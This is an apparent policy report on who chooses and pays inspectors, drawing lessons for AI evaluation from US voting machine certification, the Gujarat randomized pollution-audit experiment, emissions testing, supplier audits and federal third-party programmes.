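Of the long-established systems of private inspection, voting machine testing most closely resembles AI evaluation. The security of a voting machine, unlike the lead content of a toy, cannot be reduced to a single measurement. The machine runs complex software that its manufacturer keeps changing. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the testing laboratory, and few of the local officials who buy the machines can judge their security themselves.

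In 2007 California had computer scientists try to break into three voting systems that had passed federal testing, and within weeks they found serious weaknesses in all three. The federal government has since supervised the testing laboratories more closely and required them to try to break into the systems they test. But changes to software, including security fixes, can take most of a year to be approved.

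### The independent testing authorities

Until 2006, the National Association of State Election Directors accredited the private laboratories, which were known as independent testing authorities. They tested machines against voluntary federal standards, and several laboratories could share the work on one system. For the system Diebold sold in California, Wyle Laboratories tested the equipment and built-in software, while Ciber examined the other software and the documentation.

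State officials could learn very little about these tests. In 2006, the Berkeley computer scientist David Wagner told Congress that the test reports belonged to the manufacturer (*Testimony of Dr. David Wagner before House Committee*). If a machine failed, the laboratory told only the manufacturer. When one state's secretary of state asked a laboratory whether it had approved a particular system, the laboratory refused to say. Laboratories did not have to report a dangerous flaw unless it violated the standard, and nobody had a procedure for withdrawing approval from a bad machine.

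Approved machines sometimes failed badly. Machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, permanently lost 4,400 votes in the 2004 election. An approved system in Tarrant County, Texas, counted 100,000 votes that nobody had cast. Wagner knew of at least eight security studies in the previous five years, and every one had found new flaws in approved systems. Outside experts found one flaw three times between 1997 and 2006, but the laboratories never flagged it. The laboratories may have caught many other faults before the machines reached voters, but they kept failures secret, so nobody outside could tell how often.

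### The trouble at Ciber

In 2002 Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, and gave it the job of accrediting laboratories and certifying voting machines. The commission started an interim programme in July 2006 and assessed three of the existing laboratories. It accredited Wyle and SysTest within weeks, but not Ciber.

The commission's executive director wrote in a memo that the assessor had found problems with Ciber's management, procedures and policies (Wilkey 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*). The commission told Ciber to develop its own standardised tests instead of relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers, and to introduce checks that every required test had been done.

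The public learned in January 2007 that Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, could not document that it was doing all the required tests (Drew 2007, *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*). Many people had presumably voted on those systems in November 2006, when the commission already knew about the problem. According to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*, New York State, which had a $3 million contract with Ciber, stopped the company's tests, and the commission at first declined to release its audit.

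Ciber changed some of its procedures, but in January 2007 it answered several of the remaining criticisms with "TBD". The commission was still reviewing Ciber's application in May, when Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees. In June the commission ended the application because Ciber had not reported the change in key staff (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2007). Ciber won accreditation under the permanent programme in October 2008, on condition that the commission could observe its tests.

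The two employees who moved from Ciber to Wyle may have done good work there, since the assessor had mainly criticised how Ciber was run. But their move shows how few people tested voting machines. A regulator that excludes a laboratory may soon find the same testers working at another.

### California's top-to-bottom review

Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Wagner led the work with Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the university's Davis campus. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page lists about 40 participants, not counting those who studied access for disabled voters. For each system, one team read the source code, another read the documents, and a "red team" tried to break in.

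The reviewers had much better access than outside experts usually got. Bishop and Wagner (2007) write in *Risks of E-voting* that Bowen gave them all the equipment, source code and technical information her office had. However, Hoke and Kettyle (2007) report in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* that they started work on 31 May and did not receive the technical documents Diebold had given the federal laboratories until 13 July, a week before their report was due. The red team for the Sequoia system started on 12 June and took a little over four weeks, according to UCSB, the university's Santa Barbara campus.

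All three systems had serious weaknesses, and many came from elementary mistakes in protecting passwords and data. Malicious software could spread from one voting machine to a county's central computers, and from there to every other machine in the county. On some systems, a voter could have introduced it while voting. Bishop and Wagner wrote the public reports so that they would not serve as instructions for attackers.

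Critics called the red teams unrealistic. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the teams did not assume a county would have additional safeguards, such as procedures to keep strangers away from the machines. Matt Blaze, who reviewed source code for the project, replied that the attacks had worked because the machines' own protections had not worked (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*). Blaze was right that the testers had found real defects. But the review could not show how often an attacker would get past a careful county's precautions, and it was not designed to find out whether anyone had tampered with an election.

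Bowen withdrew the three systems' approvals on 3 August 2007 and restored them with stricter conditions on security and use.

### Why the laboratories had passed the machines

The laboratories did conformity testing, which checks a product against a written list of requirements. The red teams did adversarial testing, which looks for any way to make the product fail. Wagner had explained this difference to Congress a year earlier, saying that functional tests check for behaviour that should be present and security tests check for behaviour that should be absent.

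Suppose a standard requires a machine to ask for a password before anyone can change its settings. A conformity tester confirms that the right password works and a wrong one does not. An attacker tries to get around the password screen, or checks whether every machine in the country has the same password. A machine can pass the conformity test and still be vulnerable to the attacker. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who took part in the California review, wrote that certifiers had mostly tested general function, usability and accessibility, and had done no substantial security testing.

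One advantage of conformity testing is that two competent laboratories with the same list of requirements should reach the same result, so a regulator can defend a pass or a fail. The result of an adversarial test depends on the attackers' skill, time and access, so a regulator that wants such tests has to say how much effort it expects.

The laboratories' best defence is that they tested what the standard required. Much of Wagner's testimony supports this, even though he was criticising them. The 2002 standard required machines to be protected against many kinds of threat but prescribed no test of that protection, and the laboratories ran only the prescribed tests. The standard also exempted ordinary commercial software inside the machines from some of the testing. A laboratory that spent extra weeks attacking a client's product would have had to charge for work the client did not need for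 approval.

That defence does not excuse Ciber, which could not show that it had done even the required tests. Hoke and Kettyle found that its report on Diebold's software and documentation was only 16 pages long and explained too little about the methods and results for a reader to judge them. They considered Wyle's reports on the same system reasonably thorough. Vendors paid both laboratories, and both worked under the same standard, so vendor payment alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that hardware, which Wyle tested, had better-established test methods.

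The California review cannot show how much it mattered that vendors paid the laboratories either, because its teams differed from the laboratories in skills and task as well as client. Even if the state had paid a laboratory to apply the 2002 checklist, the laboratory might have missed many of the same weaknesses.

### What the federal government changed

The commission's full programme began in January 2007. NIST, the federal standards agency, now accredits laboratories and recommends them to the commission, whose members vote on each one. In 2008 NIST's assessors visited SysTest and found that unqualified staff had done some of the tests, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008). SysTest had also failed to document and validate its methods properly. An assessor who looked only at certificates would probably have missed these problems.

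The commission also takes part in each test, as the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026) describes. Its staff approve the test plan before the laboratory starts and review the report afterwards. They keep a copy of the approved software with a digital fingerprint, so officials can check whether their machines run the same version. The commission publishes test reports and can decertify a system, which addresses two of Wagner's main complaints.

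The commission did not adopt Wagner's proposal that it collect a fee from manufacturers and hire the laboratories itself. Manufacturers still pay the laboratories directly, typically about $1 million to test a new system. The commission's work on each test probably limits the harm this arrangement can do, but it also reduces the amount of work the government saves by delegating.

Adversarial testing came much later. The commission has required penetration tests, in which experts try to break into the system, since late 2022 (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy*, 2026), fifteen years after the California review. Congress has since written the requirement into law. Manufacturers and laboratories manage these tests, so the conflict of interest remains.

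The programme also depends on having commissioners. The last one left on 9 July 2026, after President Trump had dismissed two others. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026), staff can still certify machines under powers the commissioners had delegated, but they cannot change the guidelines or grant or revoke a laboratory's accreditation. If another laboratory turned out to have Ciber's problems, the commission could not remove it until new members took office. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that earlier vacancies also delayed new guidelines and laboratory accreditation.

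### The slow move to newer guidelines

In February 2021 the commission adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, with stronger requirements for security and accessibility. It did not accredit a laboratory to test against version 2.0 until December 2022. Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first system certified to that version in July 2025, more than four years after its adoption.

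Three more certifications had followed by October 2026. Smartmatic received one in November 2025, and Hart received another for a modified Vanguard in June 2026. In September, the commission certified a VotingWorks system after a process of nearly two years (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). Six Virginia localities were due to be the first to use Vanguard, in November 2026 (Hart InterCivic, *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard*).

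For years to come, most American voters will use machines certified to older standards. The commission expects local governments to replace about 16% of current equipment by the 2028 presidential election and just over half by 2032. Some of the replacements will meet only the older guidelines. Replacing everything in 2028 with equipment that meets version 2.0 of the guidelines would cost about $2.71 billion.

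One laboratory says it may assess a system against about 1,200 requirements. Testing Vanguard 1.0 took more than 6,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three people. If California's 40 or so reviewers had each worked full-time for five weeks, they would have spent about 8,000 hours on three systems. The two jobs covered different things, but the comparison suggests that a serious attempt to break a system need not take more work than checking it against a long list of requirements.

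### What happens when the software changes

A certificate covers a particular version of a voting system, so a manufacturer that changes its software may need approval again. Hart applied for certification of Vanguard 1.1 on 7 August 2025, a month after version 1.0 had passed. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission reports that it accepted the application 105 days later and certified the new version on 26 June 2026, 323 days after Hart applied. A single security fix might be approved faster than a new version, which can include many changes, but a manufacturer that found a serious flaw in the summer could not count on having an approved fix by the November election.

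Minor changes go through a shorter process. In August 2026 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission used it to approve a software change that switched on a sensor in time for the November election. It also approved better glue and screws for the frame around a display, since even changes that small need approval. States may then do their own reviews, which can take weeks or months.

These delays give manufacturers a reason to save up fixes for the next big version and counties a reason to keep running software with known flaws. But letting manufacturers update machines freely would also be dangerous, because an unchecked update can break a protection that a laboratory has already tested. When Hoke and Kettyle checked the Diebold system supplied for the California review, they found an uncertified component and security settings that were largely disabled.

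A regulator could reduce the delay by retesting only the parts that a change affects. It could also allow an urgent security fix after a short review and require full testing later. Both options need someone on the regulator's staff who can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one, because the manufacturer has a reason to call every change minor.

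## Experiments and field studies on who chooses and pays the inspector

The record of the voting machine laboratories cannot show how much it mattered that manufacturers paid them. A better test would change only who chooses and pays the inspectors, then compare their reports with independent measurements.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to isolating the effect of who chooses and pays the inspector. When factories hired their own pollution auditors, the auditors concealed most violations. When researchers assigned and paid the auditors and re-inspected some of their work, most of the false passes disappeared and the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution. Studies of car testing and overseas factory audits are less conclusive because the researchers could only observe existing arrangements, but they also found that inspectors were more lenient with clients who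 paid them or could switch to another inspector.

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to complaints that government inspections were failing, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors as well. An audit team visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the plant and the board.

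The court tried to keep the auditors honest. Each team needs four people with degrees in relevant subjects, and the board must recertify it every two years. A team can audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm must leave a client after three consecutive years. The board can ban auditors who file inaccurate reports and close plants that break the rules.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price had paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and an auditor who invented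 a number ran little risk.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors in 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. The money came from funds raised for the study, not from the plants.
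3. Staff from engineering colleges re-inspected a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-inspectors'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

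A team with a full load of 15 plants made 45 visits a year and could expect about nine of them to be re-inspected, so a team that habitually invented its readings could not rely on luck to avoid being caught. An auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter also lost 17,500 rupees in bonus per audit, nearly three-quarters of the average price of an audit under the old system.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants that still chose their auditors, without warning those auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. The sample over-represented plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so it may not reflect the old system exactly.

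### How many false passes the auditors reported

The first two rows below cover all the main pollutants and are approximate because they come from a statistical model. The last two cover suspended particulate matter (dust and soot in chimney gas).

| | Plant chose its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-inspectors | 56% | 62% |
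| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-inspectors | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, re-inspectors found that 44% of readings broke the limit, while auditors reported only 15%. The new system cut the gap between auditors and re-inspectors from 29 percentage points to about 5. The particulate figures show that some false reporting continued.

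Better auditors volunteering for the new system cannot explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a reason to.

### Why the readings bunched below the limit

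The legal limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of their readings between 112.5 and 150, a suspiciously narrow range. This pattern could have had an innocent explanation. Plants might have done just enough to comply because cleaning chimney gas costs money, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet.

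The re-inspectors' measurements ruled out both. Only 19% of their readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. The most likely explanation is that many auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring. A number slightly below the limit satisfied the law and probably attracted less attention than a remarkably good one, but it gave clean plants no credit for their low emissions.

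A regulator can look for this kind of bunching in reports it already has, without visiting anyone, and use what it finds to decide whose work to re-inspect. Bunching does not prove fraud, since some companies really aim for the limit.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. To combine different pollutants, they expressed each reading in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to about twice that size. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

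Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and many of them stayed above the limit.

The board's own enforcement practices probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better inspection changed behaviour where the board was willing to act on the findings.

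Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions, and the cost estimate excludes some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-inspection together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a regulator could keep re-inspection, drop random assignment and still get most of the benefit.

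Because the bonus began a year later, the timing gives some indication of its effect. At plants with assigned auditors, reported pollution fell during the first year, jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and then started to fall again. Auditors probably became more accurate because they were now paid for accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time.

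Weaker evidence suggests that re-inspection helped by itself. In the final season, auditors who had recently had a reading re-inspected became more accurate at plants that had hired them. They may have realised that someone could check those plants too.

Higher pay alone was probably not the cause. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, but a proper audit cost them about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings. The higher fee mainly made an honest audit affordable. Without re-inspection, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

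The parts also seem to depend on one another. If plants had kept the right to choose, auditors would still have gained clients by being lenient, even with re-inspections. If the researchers had assigned auditors without re-inspections, a plant could have bribed its auditor. And a randomly assigned auditor paid only 24,000 rupees could not have afforded to measure everything.

### How far the Gujarat result applies elsewhere

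The auditors in Gujarat measured quantities such as dust and dissolved solids, for which standard methods exist. A re-inspector could repeat a measurement within days and score the auditor's accuracy. Scoring accuracy is much harder when inspectors have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate, as in many AI evaluations, whoever pays for the evaluation. In those cases, a bonus for agreeing with the re-inspector would encourage inspectors to guess what the re-inspector thinks.

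The old system was also unusually bad. Small audit firms competed fiercely on price, and the board barely looked at their reports. A country where inspectors already do most of their work honestly has less to gain from the reform. But the board cooperated fully (J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* lists it as a partner), and it was known to punish the worst polluters. The same reform might achieve less under a regulator that resented it or never punished anyone.

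About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system. Some may have been exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. Assigning inspectors does not stop a plant from refusing inspection. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors and re-inspectors might get to know each other and start to collude.

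### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. The state sets the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the study period, so stations cannot compete by charging less but can compete by passing cars that should fail. Many stations also do repairs, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test.

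*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. The researchers then examined whether stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Inspection stations with more competitors nearby passed a slightly larger share of cars. About 93% of cars passed overall, and each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor seemed to raise the pass rate about three times as much as the average one.

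Nobody retested the cars, so the researchers had to infer leniency from the pass rates. Areas with more stations might have had better mechanics or better-kept cars, but the other results fit leniency much better than good mechanics. The pass rate did not rise with the number of nearby stations at those that tested only their owner's fleet, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Competition also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass dishonestly because the test tolerated fewer signs that a mechanic had just erased the car's fault records. Nor did it affect luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which needed customers most, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

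The study measures only the effect of one more rival very close by. A station with no neighbour within a fifth of a mile can still lose a driver to a station a mile away, so the total effect of letting drivers choose could be much larger. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a pattern like Gujarat's in emissions tests. Far fewer results fell just above the legal limit than just below it. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars that quickly.

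In 2010 New York revoked the licences of 66 inspection stations and suspended those of another 109, out of more than 11,000 in the study. Most stations could reasonably expect to keep their licences, and they knew that a driver whose car failed might not come back.

### What else the inspector sells

A private inspector may play down problems to keep a client or sell it something else, as Toffel (2017) notes in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*. Pierce and Toffel (2013) argue in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* that a testing firm's other products and its governance both affect how strictly it tests. Firms that can sell many other services to the people they inspect tend to be more lenient.

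A regulator could reduce inspectors' temptation to be lenient without taking away the client's choice of inspector. If emissions testers could not repair the cars they tested, losing a customer would cost them only the $11 or $27 test fee each year, not service and repair work that can be worth more than $2,000. The rule would inconvenience drivers, who would have to go to another garage for repairs, and it would reduce the temptation less for inspectors who earn most of their income from inspections.

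### Who pays for audits of overseas factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often send private auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Sometimes the brand paid, and sometimes the factory or an agent did.

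Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so the result is not just due to worse factories being more likely to pay. But they did not randomly assign who paid, and nobody re-inspected the factories to see how many violations the auditors had missed.

The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One reason may be that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid usually could not shop around for a lenient auditor. In New York the state controlled the price, but drivers chose the station, and stations still competed by being lenient. The industries differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the two studies suggest that who chooses the inspector matters at least as much as who pays.

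Audit results also depended on the auditors themselves. Teams found 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, perhaps because returning auditors become friendly with managers or keep looking at the same things. This finding supports rotating auditors, though Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent false passes. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. These differences were about as large as the effect of who paid, so a regulator that looked only at conflicts of interest would miss much of what makes one audit stricter than another.

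### When a reputation keeps an inspector honest

Defenders of private inspection often argue that inspectors depend on their reputations and will not risk them for one client. This argument is good when the client wants the truth and can eventually find out whether the inspector told it. For example, someone buying a house wants the surveyor to notice damp, and will probably discover it later if the surveyor misses it.

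Owners of polluting factories in Gujarat wanted the cheapest report that would satisfy the board. Such clients favour auditors known for leniency and avoid those known for rigour. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, many of the auditors whom the board considered best had reduced or closed their audit business and turned to consulting because they could not make a profit from accurate audits.

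Even so, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants presumably wanted a report that the board would believe, but there were too few of them to keep auditors honest across the whole market.

Brands that audit their suppliers have more reason to want the truth, because a scandal could hurt their sales, but they often cannot judge an audit's quality. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. The fire exposed the bad audit, but most bad audits never lead to a disaster that anyone investigates.

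Large, well-known firms do not always protect the public, even though they have more to lose. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Research by Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency began competing with the two leading ones. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

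A regulator might try to strengthen inspectors' reputations by publishing how accurate each one is. But if companies choose their own inspectors, a company with something to hide could use the scores to find an inaccurate one. Publishing the scores is safer when the regulator assigns inspectors or removes the least accurate ones.

### Government inspectors make mistakes too

Unlike private inspectors, civil servants don't need to please clients, but they have other weaknesses. Short and colleagues cite several studies in which government inspectors applied the same rules very differently. In others, inspectors who dealt with the same company for a long time began to give it the benefit of the doubt, and penalties became milder. In Texas, state-employed boiler inspectors were late about as often as private ones.

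Public inspectors' findings also vary with tiredness and habit, which have nothing to do with who pays. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors in the United States reported fewer violations later in their working day, and more after visiting a place that had done badly.

Alongside the audit experiment in Gujarat, the researchers tested whether more government inspection would have been enough. They arranged for recently retired board staff to make extra visits to randomly chosen plants, which raised inspections from about two a year to four. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, either in the preliminary results of Duflo and colleagues or in their full analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). Inspectors found no more of the extreme polluters through the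 extra visits, as the board's own staff were already good at choosing those plants to inspect.

### Assigning and paying inspectors centrally

Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's board assign auditors at random each year, fix their pay, and hire outside experts to re-inspect some of their work. A regulator elsewhere could do the same with few inspectors of its own, but would have to settle several practical matters that the experiment avoided.

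In Gujarat, outside funders paid for the audits through a central pool, so the plants got them free. A regulator would probably have to charge companies a levy. This need not recreate the conflict of interest, as long as the amount does not depend on the result and the company cannot withhold it from an inspector it dislikes. The regulator must also set inspectors' fees high enough to cover the cost of the work, or inspectors will skip measurements. If it sets them too high, companies will pay for waste that competition might have prevented.

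Random assignment is easiest when many inspectors can do the same job. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and the researchers assigned each firm plants in proportion to its capacity. In a specialised field with only three qualified firms, a regulator might have to choose by skill and availability, as the independent panel on English building control proposed. Without random assignment, officials could favour certain firms, but the inspected company would still not choose its inspector.

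An inspector may also need time to understand a complicated company. Duflo and colleagues give the example of a financial auditor learning a client's accounts, and suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases. An inspector who cannot be dismissed during a three-year assignment can risk annoying the company, but also has more time to become friendly with its managers.

Re-inspecting 20% of the work adds about a fifth to the total bill if each re-inspection costs as much as the original. A regulator could start at that rate and reduce it for inspectors who prove accurate, as long as every inspector still faces some unannounced checks. Re-inspectors should have no prospect of gaining the inspected companies as clients. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges met this condition because the rules allowed them to audit only a different class of plants.

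## What the inspection systems share, and the work a small regulator must keep

The researchers in Gujarat prevented most false passes without auditing every factory themselves, but they had to assign the auditors, pay them and arrange re-inspections. Any regulator that delegates inspection still has to maintain the register, set the standard, re-inspect, remove bad inspectors and make sure someone independent investigates accidents. These jobs take far fewer people than inspecting everything, but some of those people must understand the technology about as well as the inspectors do.

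### The systems side by side

The table compares the main systems on the six questions about choice, payment, standards, reports, re-inspection and losses. It simplifies a good deal, since boiler rules vary among American states and England has separate rules for tall residential buildings.

| System | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Standard | Who sees the report | Who re-inspects | Who loses from a false pass |
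|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured boilers, US states | Insurer, which the owner chose | Owner, often through the premium | Engineering code, with some judgement | Owner and usually the state | State, rarely | Insurer, up to the policy limit; then others |
| Most building work, England | Developer | Developer | Building regulations, with much judgement | Developer; council receives notices | Regulator collects indicators from firms | Owner or warranty provider |
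| Private building inspection, Washington, D.C. | Owner | Owner | Building code | City | City staff, at an unpublished rate | Owner; agency may lose its approval |
| Children's products, US | Manufacturer or importer | Manufacturer or importer | Mostly numerical limits | Client; regulator on request | Regulator, at some ports | Families and importer; laboratory may lose its acceptance |
| Radio equipment, US | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Mostly numerical limits | Regulator and, in part, the public | Certifier, about 5% of its own approvals | Users and manufacturer; laboratory may lose its recognition |
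| Medical devices, EU | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Safety rules, with much judgement | Mainly the manufacturer | Certifier monitors its own clients | Patients; certifier in some countries |
| Voting machines, US | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Long written list, plus attempts to break in | Regulator and the public | Regulator reviews every report | Voters and local governments |
| Factory pollution, Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Numerical limits | Factory and regulator | Almost nobody | Public |
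| Factory pollution, Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Numerical limits | Factory and regulator | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | Public; auditor could lose a bonus |

The inspected party pays in almost every row, but the form of payment varies. HSB, the Hartford boiler insurer, includes legally required inspections in its equipment cover, and its inspectors complete more than 500,000 inspections a year, according to its *Engineering Inspection Services*. An HSB inspector who annoys an owner therefore risks losing an insurance policy, which is worth more than a single inspection fee.

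### Which differences seem to matter

The two Gujarat rows differ in who chose the auditor, who paid and who re-inspected, and most false passes disappeared when the researchers changed all three. This is by far the strongest comparison in the table, and the studies of car testing and overseas factory audits are consistent with it. A regulator that can make only one of these reforms should probably start with re-inspection, since the other two achieve little if nobody checks the readings.

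Numerical limits alone do not stop inspectors from falsifying results. Auditors in Gujarat and several toy laboratories did so even though anyone with the right equipment could have checked their results. A numerical limit makes a false pass easier to prove, but only if someone measures again. Published reports also need checking. Copied radio test reports can go unnoticed in the FCC's files until someone compares them.

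Accreditation explains little of the difference between good and bad results, because nearly every system has it or something similar. Ciber, TÜV Rheinland and the laboratories that the CPSC later expelled had all received official approval. Accreditation is still worth keeping, since it probably keeps out many incompetent firms that nobody hears about, but a regulator that relies on it alone is doing no more than the failed systems did.

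### What the comparison cannot show

Boiler insurers have more to lose from a false pass than most inspectors do, but nobody has shown that they overlook fewer faults. The figures on punctuality are also hard to interpret. According to the Maryland Department of Labor's *Chief Boiler Inspector* (2021), inspections were overdue in August 2021 for 5.3% of insured boilers and pressure vessels (2,372 of 44,835) and 11.1% of uninsured ones (1,039 of 9,369). Insurers may well be more punctual, but the pandemic had disrupted inspections, and owners without insurance may also be slower to let an inspector in. In Texas, private and state inspectors were late about equally often.

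Comparisons over time have the same problem. The North Carolina Department of Labor (2025) credits its boiler programme with reducing deaths from one every six weeks to one every four years, roughly a 35-fold fall. Inspection probably contributed, but boilers and how people used them also changed over those decades. Separating the effects would require a comparison with a similar state that had the same boilers but did not inspect them.

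Scandals also depend partly on how closely anyone looks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems. The Loy-Lange explosion and the PIP implants became famous because people were hurt and the failures were then closely investigated. The CPSC expelled more laboratories in early 2026 than in the previous decade, mostly because it had started checking harder. A regulator that never re-inspects can have a clean record. Nor do these cases show whether public inspectors do better than private ones, because few governments have measured the errors of either.

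### Lessons from eight federal programmes

McAllister studied eight American programmes in which federal agencies rely on private inspectors. Four enforce compulsory rules for imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment. The others cover workplace equipment, organic food, and labels for products that save energy or water. She read the rules and official reports and interviewed 20 agency staff and other experts, so her work shows more about how the programmes ran than about whether they made anyone safer. In December 2012, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, formal advice to federal agencies based on her work.

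Her most useful finding for a small regulator is that delegation can take a lot of staff time before it saves any. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried using six private certification firms to audit foreign shrimp producers. The firms reported on checklists that they met nearly all the requirements, but when FDA staff visited, they found that most firms did not fully meet the majority of them. Each visit took at least four people three to five days, or 72 to 120 working days of staff time for all six firms, excluding travel.

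The FDA then assessed 28 of the firms' audits. Only four showed that the auditor understood how to identify and control the relevant food hazards. Some auditors applied another country's standards, although the FDA had told them which to use. The agency concluded that it would need to train auditors and its own staff before running a full programme.

The organic food programme delegated work to certifiers without enough staff to supervise them. In 2007 it had nine employees and a budget of $1.5 million. Government auditors later found that it had never made the required site review of 5 of its 44 foreign certifiers, and had waited more than two years after conditional accreditation to review another 24. Without clear rules, certifiers had also developed different ideas of what counted as a serious violation.

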